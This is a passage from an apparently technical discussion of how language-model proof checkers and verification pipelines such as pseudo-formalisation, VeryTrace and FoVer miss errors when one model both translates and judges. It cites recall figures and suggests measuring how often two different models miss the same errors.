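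In pseudo-formalisation, the same model writes the modules, compares them with the original, judges them and assesses the objections. If it misreads the shop's offer as a discount on the extra pens only, it may write that misreading into the premises. It could then misread the original the same way during the comparison and find the module faithful. When judging the module, it would find that the argument follows from its premises.

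Repeated runs offer some evidence of shared mistakes. On FirstProofGradingBench, one run with modules found 66% of the errors. If misses were independent between runs, a second run would have raised this to 88%, but recall reached only 71% even with more runs. The plain judge's recall barely rose. The small gain with modules is partly due to the design, because those runs all reused one rewritten version of each proof. The results also suggest that some errors are hard for GPT-5.5 to find even with repeated runs. GPT-5.5 had also merged the referees' reports into the list of errors and decided which objections matched them, so the scoring could miss the same kinds of errors.

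VeryTrace uses one model to extract the question's conditions, translate the solution and perform the model checks. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the solution from the model during extraction raised success from 86.7% to 90.0% on AIME, a difference of one problem, and from 88.4% to 94.7% on small planning tasks. It lowered success from 70.7% to 69.3% on family relationships. Hiding the solution can't help if the model extracts the wrong conditions from the question alone.

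The protection is also incomplete, because the later translation prompt instructs the model to add any further assumptions in the solution. For variant (b), the model could add "the discount applies only to pens above ten" to a list that already contains the real offer. Detecting the conflict would then depend on a model check.

Program checks are less exposed to this problem because a calculator doesn't make the same misreadings as a language model, but they check only what the translator gives them. FoVer avoids translation when it labels its training steps, because they are already formal. Chi and Wang translate their steps into English after the prover has checked them. If the translating model removes a planted error, the English step is correct but still labelled "wrong".

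Using a different model to judge might reduce the overlap, though models with similar training could still misread the same sentence. Neither the pseudo-formalisation study nor the VeryTrace study reports a version in which one model translates and an unrelated one judges. A developer could measure the overlap by running both models on solutions with known errors and counting the errors both miss.
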